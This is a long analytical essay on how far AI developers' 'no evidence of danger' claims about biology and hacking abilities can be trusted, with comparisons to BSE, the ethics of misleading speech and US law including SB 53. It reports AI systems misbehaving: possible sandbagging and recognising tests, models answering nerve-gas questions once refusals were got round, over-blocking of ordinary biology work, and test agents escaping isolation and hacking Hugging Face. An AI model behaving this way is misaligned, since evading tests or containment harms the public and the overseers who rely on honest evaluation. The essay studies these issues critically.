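Some of Marcus's own figures are weaker evidence than they look. On each of the five tasks, more biologists scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, and he compared this with tossing five coins and getting five tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 biologists did all five tasks, so if the more able ones happened to be in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to do better on all five. He also noted that on one task, four of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with one of the 25 without it. With so few people, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in GPT-4's favour about 17% of the time.

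The words "at most" were the least justified in OpenAI's report, because the gain of 0.88 points was its best estimate and the true gain could have been larger. If the footnote refers to the biologists, the 90% confidence interval for their gain lies above zero but could extend to nearly 1.8 points, almost twice the estimate.

OpenAI intended the study as a "tripwire" that would warn of danger, but it had not worked out how much uplift would be dangerous. It used a score of 8 as a sign of increased concern and said more research was needed on where to set such thresholds. The experiment could have detected a very large gain, but even that would not have settled whether GPT-4 was dangerous.

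Semafor quoted the website Gizmodo, which suspected that OpenAI wanted to calm policymakers. But a company trying only to reassure would probably have left out the footnote, and OpenAI also listed ten limitations of the study. It had a good reason to keep the study small, because participants would learn more about biological weapons. Someone who read only "at most a mild uplift" would not have expected the report's discussion section to say that the version of GPT-4 without refusals may help experts find information about biological threats.

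### High scores and no stated limit

By the spring of 2025, models were doing so well on biology tests that developers had to explain why the scores did not show danger. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for its model o3, which matched or beat human experts on three of them. o3 scored so high on the fourth that OpenAI described the test as "reaching saturation", meaning that it could hardly distinguish between good models any more. OpenAI still placed o3 below its High threshold. It wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but did not say what test result would have put them over the threshold.

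Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the most difficult stages of making a weapon. The company gave the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests but no human scores for comparison. Readers could not tell whether the company thought the model knew less than an expert or thought expert knowledge was not enough to make the model dangerous.

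Anthropic decided in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 might be dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, but that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, was not. It gave thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain why a score above them would be worrying. For an earlier model, Anthropic had declared one set of biology questions saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. It later reported that the Claude 4 models' results on the same questions were below the threshold, without mentioning its earlier judgment.

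The companies may have had good reasons to discount high scores, since an exam leaves out the laboratory work. But that reasoning also limits what the tests can show. Low scores would have been reassuring, but these models scored high. It is hard to see what score on these tests would have counted as evidence of danger if one as good as an expert's did not.

Developers' hacking tests had similar problems. In "capture the flag" challenges, a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's Deep Research, a product for long research tasks, solved 70% of the professional-level challenges without internet access. OpenAI said its models did not do well enough at these challenges to be dangerous, but it did not say how well a model would have to do to be dangerous. Google DeepMind did not state a limit for its hacking tests either, but its models' scores were low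 enough to make its conclusion believable.

Some scores also depended heavily on how the company ran the test. Anthropic tested two of its models on a selection of AI research tasks and scored the older one 0.21 and the newer one 0.24. METR had earlier scored the older model 0.51 on the same tasks. Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable, which may be true, but the gap between the two testers' scores for the older model was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72.

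These companies at least published enough for outsiders to find such problems. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and hacking dangers but did not publish the results. Amazon described a small amount of testing of its Nova models but also gave no results. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had published nothing about whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. Anyone can download and retrain Llama and DeepSeek models, so their developers cannot rely on refusals to keep them safe. It would have been easy to say that there was "no public evidence" of danger from these models, but readers would have learned almost nothing about the risk from that statement.

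### From "not capable" to "cannot rule out"

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all began to say that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. They said they had added safeguards because they could no longer be confident the abilities were absent, but they did not claim to have proof that the models had them.

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it cannot do something dangerous, or because nobody can get it to do so. The second argument depends on filters that block dangerous answers, and on security that stops criminals from stealing the model and removing the filters. A developer who switches from the first argument to the second still relies on null results, but now has to show that testers who tried hard to get past the safeguards failed.

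Developers gave very different amounts of evidence that their safeguards worked. Anthropic and OpenAI described their filters and published reasonable evidence that these were hard to get past. In its report, Google DeepMind said almost nothing about how its safeguards worked. xAI reported that even without filters, its model answered 0% of the harmful requests in a test, or 1% when testers used a trick to get round its refusals. The model reportedly answered direct questions about making sarin, a nerve gas. xAI may have deliberately kept its safeguards narrow, but a reader of the 0% figure would not have expected the model to answer those questions.

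Outside testers have since shown that a good search can find faulty safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests by SecureBio, an independent evaluator that OpenAI gave access to the model three weeks before its release. In one test, SecureBio asked the model to help someone get past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on their orders. The version with all its safeguards refused every time. SecureBio also tested a version without OpenAI's separate filters, to see whether the model itself would refuse. It refused only 2.1% of the requests, although earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same conditions.

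SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. A tester with access only to the finished product would have missed the weakness because the filters hid it. It mattered because attackers sometimes get past filters, and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers.

Extra caution also has a drawback, because if a company blocks whatever it cannot prove safe, most of the people it turns away may be students and scientists with ordinary questions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked on that model by about 85%, because it had been blocking too much harmless work. It still blocked requests on riskier subjects such as virology and toxicology.

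### Five statements from 2026

By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accepted that their best models could help someone make a known biological weapon, so their reports that a model has not reached a threshold now mostly concern higher thresholds. Anthropic uses "CB-1" for the ability to help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model reaches "CB-2" if it can do the work of the rare experts a group would need to develop a new weapon. The table compares five statements that a model had not reached a threshold.

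| Model and date | Claim | Main evidence | Outside testing | Doubt expressed in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, June | "does not cross" CB-2 | Anthropic's judgement of its own tests | METR, on AI research | "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Does not reach Critical in cybersecurity | Could not complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself | METR on AI research and SecureBio on biology, with safeguards removed | None |
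| Claude Opus 5, July | Does not have CB-2 abilities | Partly a comparison with Mythos 5 | UK AI Security Institute, on hacking | None |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | "falls short of" CB-2 | A small number of experts, plus automated tests | On autonomy, but none disclosed on chemistry or biology | "some uncertainty" |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | High in biology, so not Critical | Separate tests for the two thresholds | SecureBio on biology, with safeguards removed | None |

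The statement about GPT-5.6 is the most plainly worded of the five and one of the best supported. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws unaided, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. GPT-5.6 Sol could find flaws and produce parts of an attack, but according to OpenAI it could not carry out a whole attack by itself. Readers can compare that result with the threshold and see why the company thought the model fell short.

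In August, the same process of testing and expert assessment led OpenAI to say that it could not rule out Critical ability in its next model, and in September the company released GPT-6 Astra as a Critical model. This shows that OpenAI's tests and judgement could lead it to report a danger, but it does not prove that the company was right about GPT-5.6, because better tools might have helped that model finish an attack.

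*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes OpenAI's decision, in a single report, that Astra reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement while its sister model, Sol, did not. The tests therefore detect some difference between two similar models, but the decision doesn't show how close Sol came to the threshold. Ability increases gradually, so a model just below the threshold may be almost as dangerous as one just above it.

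For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's wording was more careful and its evidence was thinner. The judgement depended heavily on experts who worked with the model and assessed whether it showed the ideas and strategic sense of a top scientist. There may have been fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Experts can notice weaknesses that an exam would not reveal, but with so few, the result depends greatly on who they were and how they used the model.

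One of the automated tests may also have underestimated the model's ability. In this test, the model designs sequences of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. Human participants had two to three hours, which would cost $300 to $750 at a specialist's rate of $150 to $250 an hour. The model had two hours of tool use and a budget of one million tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, which would cost about $50. Models often do better on hard problems when they can work for longer, so Anthropic could have checked whether a larger budget raised the score.

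Anthropic gave outside testers a nearly finished version of Mythos 5.1 to assess whether it might act dangerously on its own, but disclosed no outside assessment of its chemical and biological abilities. The public evidence still makes it more likely than not that the model falls short of CB-2. Anthropic said it was somewhat uncertain about this and kept the model's biological safeguards in place, so public safety did not depend only on Anthropic's judgement being right.

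A developer's admission of doubt can be left out of the summary of a later report, as happened with Claude Opus 5. In June, Anthropic called its verdict on Mythos 5 much less clear than earlier ones, and said that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In July, it said that Opus 5 did not have CB-2 abilities and posed no greater chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 was a borderline case, that comparison offers only limited reassurance. The summary of the July report did not repeat the doubt about Mythos 5.

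The thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated the company's thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research. Anthropic had reason to revise them as it learned more about the risks. But a model that "does not cross" CB-2 in June and one that "falls short" of it in September may have been judged against different thresholds, so the two statements do not show that nothing changed in between.

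That report is also unusually open about how it could be wrong. It divides its argument about misbehaving models into separate claims and states how confident Anthropic is in each, from "somewhat unlikely" to "very unlikely". Its listed limitations include the possibilities that models have stronger hidden abilities and recognise tests more often than the company believes. A critic can therefore challenge one step without having to accept or reject the whole argument.

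### Testing for abilities beyond an expert's

The claim about GPT-6.2 Astra and biology had the best outside testing of the five. SecureBio received the model on 26 October, gave OpenAI its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. It could also test a version without biological safeguards. The first version it tested scored about 61% on a virology exam on which experts with doctorates had averaged 21.6%.

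These scores support OpenAI's decision to treat the model as High. They are much weaker evidence about whether it is Critical, because every leading model now far outscores the experts on exams like this, and the question for Critical is whether Astra could do something that hardly any human expert can. SecureBio found no sudden jump in ability compared with earlier models. If those models were below Critical, that is some evidence that Astra is too, although small gains can also add up to reach the threshold.

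OpenAI has been trying out tests that might measure such abilities. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics so that the answers would not already be on the internet. In another test, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory.

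Using unpublished results is clever, but 21 is a small number. If a model predicted 14 of the 21 correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from 43% to 85%, so the model might be worse than a coin toss or better than most scientists. OpenAI fairly describes the test as exploratory.

Mowshowitz doubts that GPT-6.2 Astra qualifies as Critical in biology, but he is not confident that it doesn't. It scored slightly lower than the previous model on some biology tests, and he worries about "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. OpenAI's report said the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. A small drop in scores has many ordinary explanations, and SecureBio's results also went up on some tests and down on others. But a developer that wants to use a low score as reassurance has to consider sandbagging.

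### Evidence that tests exaggerate the danger

Some evidence suggests that developers' biology tests make models look more dangerous than they are. During the GPT-4 study, OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous information a quick internet search could already find. Because bioterrorism is nevertheless rare, OpenAI inferred that people who want to make biological weapons are more likely to be held back by a lack of laboratories and practical skills, which a model's answers cannot fully supply.

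*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks like those involved in making a virus. Some had AI models and the others had only the internet. The people with models did 1.42 times as well, but the difference was not statistically significant. This advantage is much smaller than the models' exam results would suggest, since the best models were by then outscoring experts.

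However, the trial is itself a null result. Its 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI making novices anywhere from somewhat worse at the work to more than twice as good. The trial also tested models from mid-2025. It is good evidence that exam scores do not translate directly into laboratory skill, but these limits make it weak evidence that today's models give novices no useful help.

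Experts may gain more, because they can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. Anthropic ran trials for Claude Mythos Preview in which people planned virology work and catastrophic biological scenarios. Biologists with doctorates scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 with the model's help and 0.37 with the internet alone, a statistically significant difference. But the judges did not think even the best plan would fully work. A developer could truthfully report that result as a large uplift or as a failure to produce a fully workable plan. Nobody appears to have measured how much models help experts in a laboratory, where the answer would matter most.

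### How far the comparison with BSE holds

As the comparison with scrapie weakened, the case that beef was safe came to depend on the offal ban. AI developers have similarly moved from saying that their models lack dangerous abilities to relying on safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. The claim that Fable is safe to release depends on those safeguards working, just as the safety of beef depended on slaughterhouses following the ban.

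British officials were much less open about this, even with the slaughterhouse staff who had to carry out the ban, than the leading AI developers are. Anthropic has said publicly that Mythos 5 could help dangerous people if it had no safeguards, so its engineers have little reason to think the safeguards are just for show.

Developers also argue by analogy, as officials did with scrapie. One such argument is that Opus 5 is below the threshold because it is no more dangerous than Mythos 5, which is below it. But a developer can give both models the same tests and compare the results within days, whereas an experiment on cattle could take several years.

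This speed is the biggest difference between the two cases. Unlike vCJD, an AI model's abilities have no incubation period. If testers miss one, the reason is usually something they could change, such as the tasks, the tools or the time allowed. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it assessed the new versions against its thresholds again before releasing them. A developer that says "we found nothing" after a weak test therefore has less excuse than Calman did, because it could often run a better one.

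Developers can also check whether a test can detect danger by trying it on a model they already know is dangerous, or on the model being tested with its refusals removed. British scientists could not infect people with BSE to find out whether the surveillance unit would notice.

In other ways, the developers have the harder job. Scientists had studied scrapie for decades, but Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November, so a null result for one model soon applies to a product that fewer and fewer people use. Models also increasingly recognise tests and might behave differently in them, a problem vets did not face when they examined cows for BSE.

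Like MAFF, AI developers are judging products that they have reasons to protect. But a developer that announces a dangerously capable model is also advertising its capability, whereas news of BSE could only hurt beef sales. This may partly explain why developers have been quicker to admit danger. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its next model and told the public the next day, while MAFF kept news of BSE from most doctors for more than a year.

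Once a product is in use, surveillance can find dangers that the tests missed. The CJD unit had to wait for people to fall ill, but a company that runs its own model can look for people trying to misuse it before anyone is hurt. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons. This monitoring does not work for models that people download and run on their own computers, including those whose developers published no tests.

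## When the speaker is at fault, in ethics and in law

Four managers at four paint companies each tell the public, "We have found no evidence that our paint gives off dangerous fumes." All four statements are true, and all four paints later make people ill.

- Anna knew that her laboratory had measured the fumes for only a day, and that this kind of paint releases most of them in its second week.
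- Ben received a one-line summary, "no dangerous fumes found", and never asked how long the laboratory had measured.
- Carla's laboratory offered her a two-week test. She turned it down because she did not want a bad result on file.
- David paid for the two-week test and had an outside chemist check the method. The test had a 95% chance of catching dangerous paint, but it missed his.

Anna knows that the test wasn't good enough and that her customers will assume it was. The philosopher Jennifer Saul, in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), argues that misleading people in this way is usually no better than lying to them. In one of her examples, George wants to kill Frieda, who has a deadly peanut allergy, and cooks her dinner in peanut oil. She asks whether he put any peanuts in it, and he truthfully answers that he didn't. Nobody would think better of George for avoiding a lie.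 Anna is less wicked than George because she doesn't want to hurt anyone, but her customers are as badly informed as Frieda. She should also have told them how long the test lasted.

Ben's case is harder. Holly Smith, in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), discusses a doctor who does not keep up with the medical journals and gives a premature baby too much oxygen, which damages the baby's eyes. She calls the failure to read a "benighting act" and asks whether blame for it extends to the harmful treatment, which the doctor thought was correct. The people in her cases know, when they fail to inform themselves, that they are risking such a mistake. Ben may never have thought about the risk. Gideon Rosen, in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), argues that people who do wrong out of ignorance deserve blame only if their ignorance results from something they knew was wrong. On that view, Ben may be blameless.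 George Sher, in *Who Knew?* (2009), disagrees. He describes a woman who forgets that she has left her dog in a hot car. Most people would blame her even though she did not know what she was doing.

Whoever is right about blame, Ben had a duty to his customers to call the laboratory, because he was inviting them to rely on his word and they couldn't call the laboratory themselves. How much a speaker has to ask also depends on their job. A receptionist who reads out the company's statement can reasonably trust it without checking, but the manager who decides whether to sell the paint can't.

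Carla knows as much as Anna about how weak her evidence is, and she also stopped anyone from getting better evidence. Anna could have avoided misleading people by explaining the limits of her test. If Carla had explained the limits of her evidence, her customers could still have complained that she owed them the test. She turned it down because she thought it might show that the paint was dangerous. She might say in her defence that she did not know it was, but American courts sometimes treat such "willful blindness" as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that willful blindness requires a person to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to deliberately avoid learning of it. Carla might not meet that standard if she thought the danger was possible but unlikely.

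David did nothing wrong. Even a test as good as his misses some dangerous paints, so careful people will sometimes be wrong. He owes his customers a prompt correction when the first of them falls ill. If he keeps repeating his claim after that, he is doing what Anna did.

Real speakers seldom fit one of these descriptions exactly. When Calman said there was "no evidence whatever" about BSE, he would have known, like Anna, that the harm could appear after the search had ended. Unlike her, he seems to have had other reasons for thinking beef was safe. The ministry was closer to Carla, because it could have surveyed slaughterhouse cattle and did not, although nobody has shown that it avoided the survey for fear of the result.

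### "What I said was true"

A speaker accused of misleading people can reply that the words were true and the hearers drew the false conclusion themselves. The philosopher Jonathan Adler gave the best argument for this defence in *Lying, Deceiving, or Falsely Implicating* (1997): adults are responsible for their own reasoning, so someone who infers more than a speaker said is partly responsible for the mistake. There is also a practical reason to accept the defence, which is that scientists have to speak carefully and would have to stop speaking in public if they were to blame for every careless reading.

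Literal truth works as a defence when the hearer can ask another question. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked Samuel Bronston, a film producer, whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied truthfully that his company had had one, but did not mention his own past account. The Supreme Court threw out his perjury conviction because the lawyer should have noticed that Bronston had not answered the question, and should have asked again.

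Speakers who could predict a false conclusion and prevent it with a few words can't excuse themselves by saying that the hearer drew it. That defence works when the hearer's conclusion is strange, but inferring "no harm" from "no evidence of harm" is reasonable if the hearer assumes that the speaker is being helpful. Someone who hears a health official on the radio also can't question the official. Even if the hearer is partly to blame, that doesn't have to reduce the speaker's blame, just as a burglar is still fully to blame for a burglary when the homeowner left the door unlocked.

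### "I believed it was safe"

A sincere speaker is not a liar, which is largely why the BSE inquiry found that the government had not lied. Defenders can go further and argue that people can act only on what they believe, and that an official who has honestly weighed the evidence and thinks beef is safe seems to be doing the job properly by telling people so.

The English mathematician William Clifford answered this in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) with a story about a shipowner. The owner has doubts about an old ship, talks himself out of them, and sends it to sea full of emigrants, where it sinks. Clifford accepts that the owner sincerely believed the ship was sound, but says that he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". He adds that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. By the same reasoning, Carla would have behaved just as badly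 if her paint had turned out to be harmless.

Clifford's standard is demanding, and many people hold honest beliefs on poor evidence without deserving much blame. But the defence has another weakness that does not depend on his standard, because a speaker can be sincere about the danger and still mislead people about how well anyone has looked for it. Suppose an official believes that beef is safe because scrapie never infected people, and knows that the surveillance of human cases is too new to show anything. If the official says only that there is no evidence of human cases, the public will think that the surveillance supports the reassurance, and they will be wrong about that even if beef is safe. The official should instead give the comparison with scrapie as the reason, so that people can judge it.

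### "The full story would have caused needless alarm"

This defence is strongest for vaccines, the case that the BSE inquiry found hardest. Suppose a million children are due for a vaccine, and a warning about a possible contaminant would lead 1% of parents to refuse the vaccine. If an unvaccinated child has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying of the disease, about 10 children would die because of the warning. If the risk from the contaminant is at most 1 in 10 million, it would probably kill none. An official who knew these numbers would have a strong case for not mentioning the contaminant.

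But the official would have to know that the contaminant's risk was that low. By the rule of three, establishing a bound of 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million vaccinated children with no cases of harm. If the official has records of only 30,000 children, the bound is 1 in 10,000, which could mean as many as 100 deaths among the million. The official may have other grounds for confidence, such as knowing how the vaccine was made. Without them, an official who calls the alarm "needless" is assuming that the risk is low, which the search was supposed to establish.

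The defence also works badly as a policy. In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok proposed testing a deception by asking whether one could defend it openly to the people it affects. If a health department announced, "We will leave out uncertainties that might worry you," people would stop trusting its reassurances, including the sound ones. Companies have less claim to the defence, because preventing alarm also protects their sales. Anna's customers could have used another paint at little risk.

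### Opinions that imply an inquiry

In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court explained in detail when a sincere opinion misleads under American securities law. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. Johnson & Johnson had allegedly paid the company kickbacks for persuading doctors to prescribe Johnson & Johnson's drugs. SCOTUSblog's *An opinion on opinions* quotes both the statement and the allegations. Omnicare later agreed to settlements of almost $200 million without admitting guilt.

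The investors did not claim that Omnicare had disbelieved its own statement. The Court agreed with the company that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but held that it can still mislead by leaving something out. If a company writes, "We believe our conduct is lawful," a reasonable investor will assume that it made some meaningful legal inquiry, such as consulting a lawyer. If it made none and didn't say so, the sentence can be misleading even though the company believes it. SEC Actions' *Omnicare* quotes the Court's standard that an investor can expect an opinion to fit "the information in the issuer's possession at the time".

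Someone who hears "no evidence of harm" and assumes that somebody has looked is reasoning in much the same way. The Court made the speaker responsible for such an assumption when it is reasonable.

But the Court did not require companies to disclose every fact that points the other way, because investors know that people weigh conflicting evidence before they form an opinion. Courts must also consider any nearby caveats. And investors who sue have to identify particular facts about the inquiry the company made or failed to make, which the Court called "no small task", as Troutman's *In Omnicare, Supreme Court Draws Distinction Between Factual Misstatements and Factual Omissions* explains. Outsiders usually cannot find out what a company did not do. The Court did not decide whether Omnicare had misled anyone, and sent the case back to the lower courts.

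Justice Antonin Scalia thought the majority had gone too far. According to Wiggin's *Supreme Court Update*, he wrote that most opinions do not imply any particular amount of investigation. He made an exception for experts, such as a jeweller who values a ring. His view suits ordinary conversation better than the majority's, since people who say they believe a restaurant is open have not necessarily checked. But it would offer little defence to a chief medical officer or an AI company describing its own model, because the public listens to both as experts.

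### A cold remedy and a sunburn treatment

In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court considered a statement much closer to "no evidence of harm". Matrixx sold Zicam, a zinc gel that people put in their noses to treat colds. Doctors had told the company about patients who lost their sense of smell after using it. When two researchers planned to present such cases at a conference, Matrixx told them that they could not use its name or its products' names. In February 2004, after the press reported the complaints, the company called suggestions that Zicam caused the loss "completely unfounded and misleading". It added that no clinical trial of such gels had produced a single report of a damaged sense of smell.

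The statement about the trials may well have been true, but the trials had tested whether zinc relieved colds. If 150 people used the gel in them, then by the rule of three the data would be compatible with 2% of users losing their sense of smell. Less than three weeks after the statement, Matrixx reported that a panel of scientists it had convened found "insufficient scientific evidence" to determine whether zinc affected smell. The company had earlier called the alleged link "unfounded", and the Court noted that Matrixx had done no studies of its own to disprove it.

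Matrixx argued that it had no duty to tell investors about the doctors' reports, because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Court unanimously rejected this. Doctors and regulators often act on evidence that is not statistically significant, so a reasonable investor might want to know about it too. The ruling let the lawsuit go ahead but did not establish that Matrixx had committed fraud. It also left companies free to say nothing. The case against Matrixx rested on its confident statements about its sales and its product's safety, which the reports undermined.

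The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising in the United States, has a stricter rule, which requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for a factual claim before they publish it. The FTC set out the rule in a 1972 case about Pfizer's advertisements for a sunburn treatment and explained it further in a 1980s policy statement. How much evidence an advertiser needs depends on the product, the claim, the cost of getting the evidence, what experts in the field would expect, and the harm if the claim is false. An advertiser that mentions tests must have at least the test evidence its advertisement implies.

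Under this rule the FTC does not have to prove that a claim is false. A company that advertises its paint as safe because nobody has shown otherwise breaks the rule even if the paint is harmless. The rule also covers what an advertisement implies, so a company cannot avoid liability by writing "no evidence of harm" if ordinary readers would take that to mean "safe". David would have a good defence, but Ben would be liable along with Anna and Carla, because it makes no difference whether he thought to ask.

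### California's rule for AI developers

SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, applies similar ideas to the largest AI models. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk. "Materially" means, roughly, in a way that would matter to people relying on the statement. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

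The law exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so a developer that sincerely believes its model is harmless still needs reasonable grounds for saying so. Legislators added this exemption late, at about the same time as they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as reproduced by Public.Law, the penalty applies to each violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face this penalty. Smaller developers of equally powerful models must also avoid misleading statements, but that section sets no penalty for them if they don't.

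A ban on misleading statements might encourage companies to say less. Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online guide to the law, debated this, and one thought the ban was worthwhile only if developers also had to say something detailed about catastrophic risk. SB 53 does require this of large developers, who must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results with each new model, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details, but must describe the kind of information removed and why. They do not have to state how likely their tests were to find a danger.

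Lawmakers meant the state to check some of this. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes the law as relying on companies to manage their risks and disclose their evidence, and on government bodies to verify their claims. In September 2026, California also passed laws to create a state-recognised system of independent AI audits (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

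The first public accusation under SB 53, which requires large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks, concerned a null result. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it rated High for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI's framework required extra protections against such a model deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the protections were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one "did not demonstrate" that ability in its tests. Nolan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

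OpenAI had also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests. That admission makes it hard to accuse the company of misleading people about its evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the evidence was good enough to justify leaving out the protections. The Midas Project argued that it wasn't, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already scored highest in the world on tests of completing tasks independently. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public case under SB 53 appears to have followed.

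### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for compulsory reporting. Most of the incidents the law lists as reportable involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. In August, OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

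California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, partly over allegedly misleading safety statements. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models well and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. He calls these assurances "misleading to both OpenAI's customers and the public". He also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that the company has since admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

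"Ignored or missed" covers both Anna and Ben. The difference between them matters a great deal morally, but less under the law Bonta chose. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. A business can break the unfair competition law by making statements likely to deceive the public, whether or not it meant to. That law also lets plaintiffs rely on breaches of other laws, so SB 53 could still become part of the case.

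OpenAI disputes these allegations. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that a company spokesman said the suit singled OpenAI out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack. Those reports show openness after the attack, but the charge of misleading people mostly concerns what OpenAI said before it. The assurances Bonta describes are also stronger than a no-evidence statement. A company that promises secure testing has made a claim about its own precautions, which it can check far more easily than a model's abilities.

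Others have also sued under consumer laws. In June, Florida accused OpenAI of deceptively marketing ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). In November, the campaign group Public Citizen and three other organisations sued five AI companies under California's unfair competition law over models that had acted outside human control (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

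### One AI statement under each rule

Suppose a large AI developer called Larch publishes this sentence with a new model: "Our evaluations found no evidence that the model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon." Larch gave the model 40 tasks, with one attempt at each, and tested a version that refused half of them. Its testers privately estimated that these tests had a 30% chance of revealing the ability if the model had it. They asked for three more weeks and a version that did not refuse. Larch released the model without waiting.

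If the probability of danger was 20% before the tests, finding nothing lowered it to about 15%. Most readers would assume it was close to zero. The sentence is true, but it misleads them about how thorough the search was, and Larch could have prevented this by publishing its testers' estimate.

How the law would treat Larch depends partly on where the sentence appeared.

| Rule | Where it applies | Does a sincere belief excuse the company? | Who can sue |
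|---|---|---|---|
| *Omnicare* | Documents offering new shares to the public | No, if it left out facts that make its opinion misleading | Investors who bought the shares |
| *Matrixx* | Statements connected with trading in shares | Usually, unless it was reckless | Investors and the federal securities regulator |
| Reasonable basis | Advertising | No | The FTC |
| SB 53 | Statements about catastrophic risk from the largest AI models | Only if the statement was also reasonable | California's Attorney General |

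In a system card, the sentence would fall under SB 53 because it concerns expert-level help with a biological weapon. If the chief executive had read the testers' estimate, Larch would struggle to show good faith. If the chief executive had never asked how good the tests were, Larch might show good faith but would still have to argue that the statement was reasonable, which would be difficult because its own staff had said the tests were inadequate. If the tests had a 90% chance of finding the ability, the exemption should protect Larch even if the model later proved dangerous.

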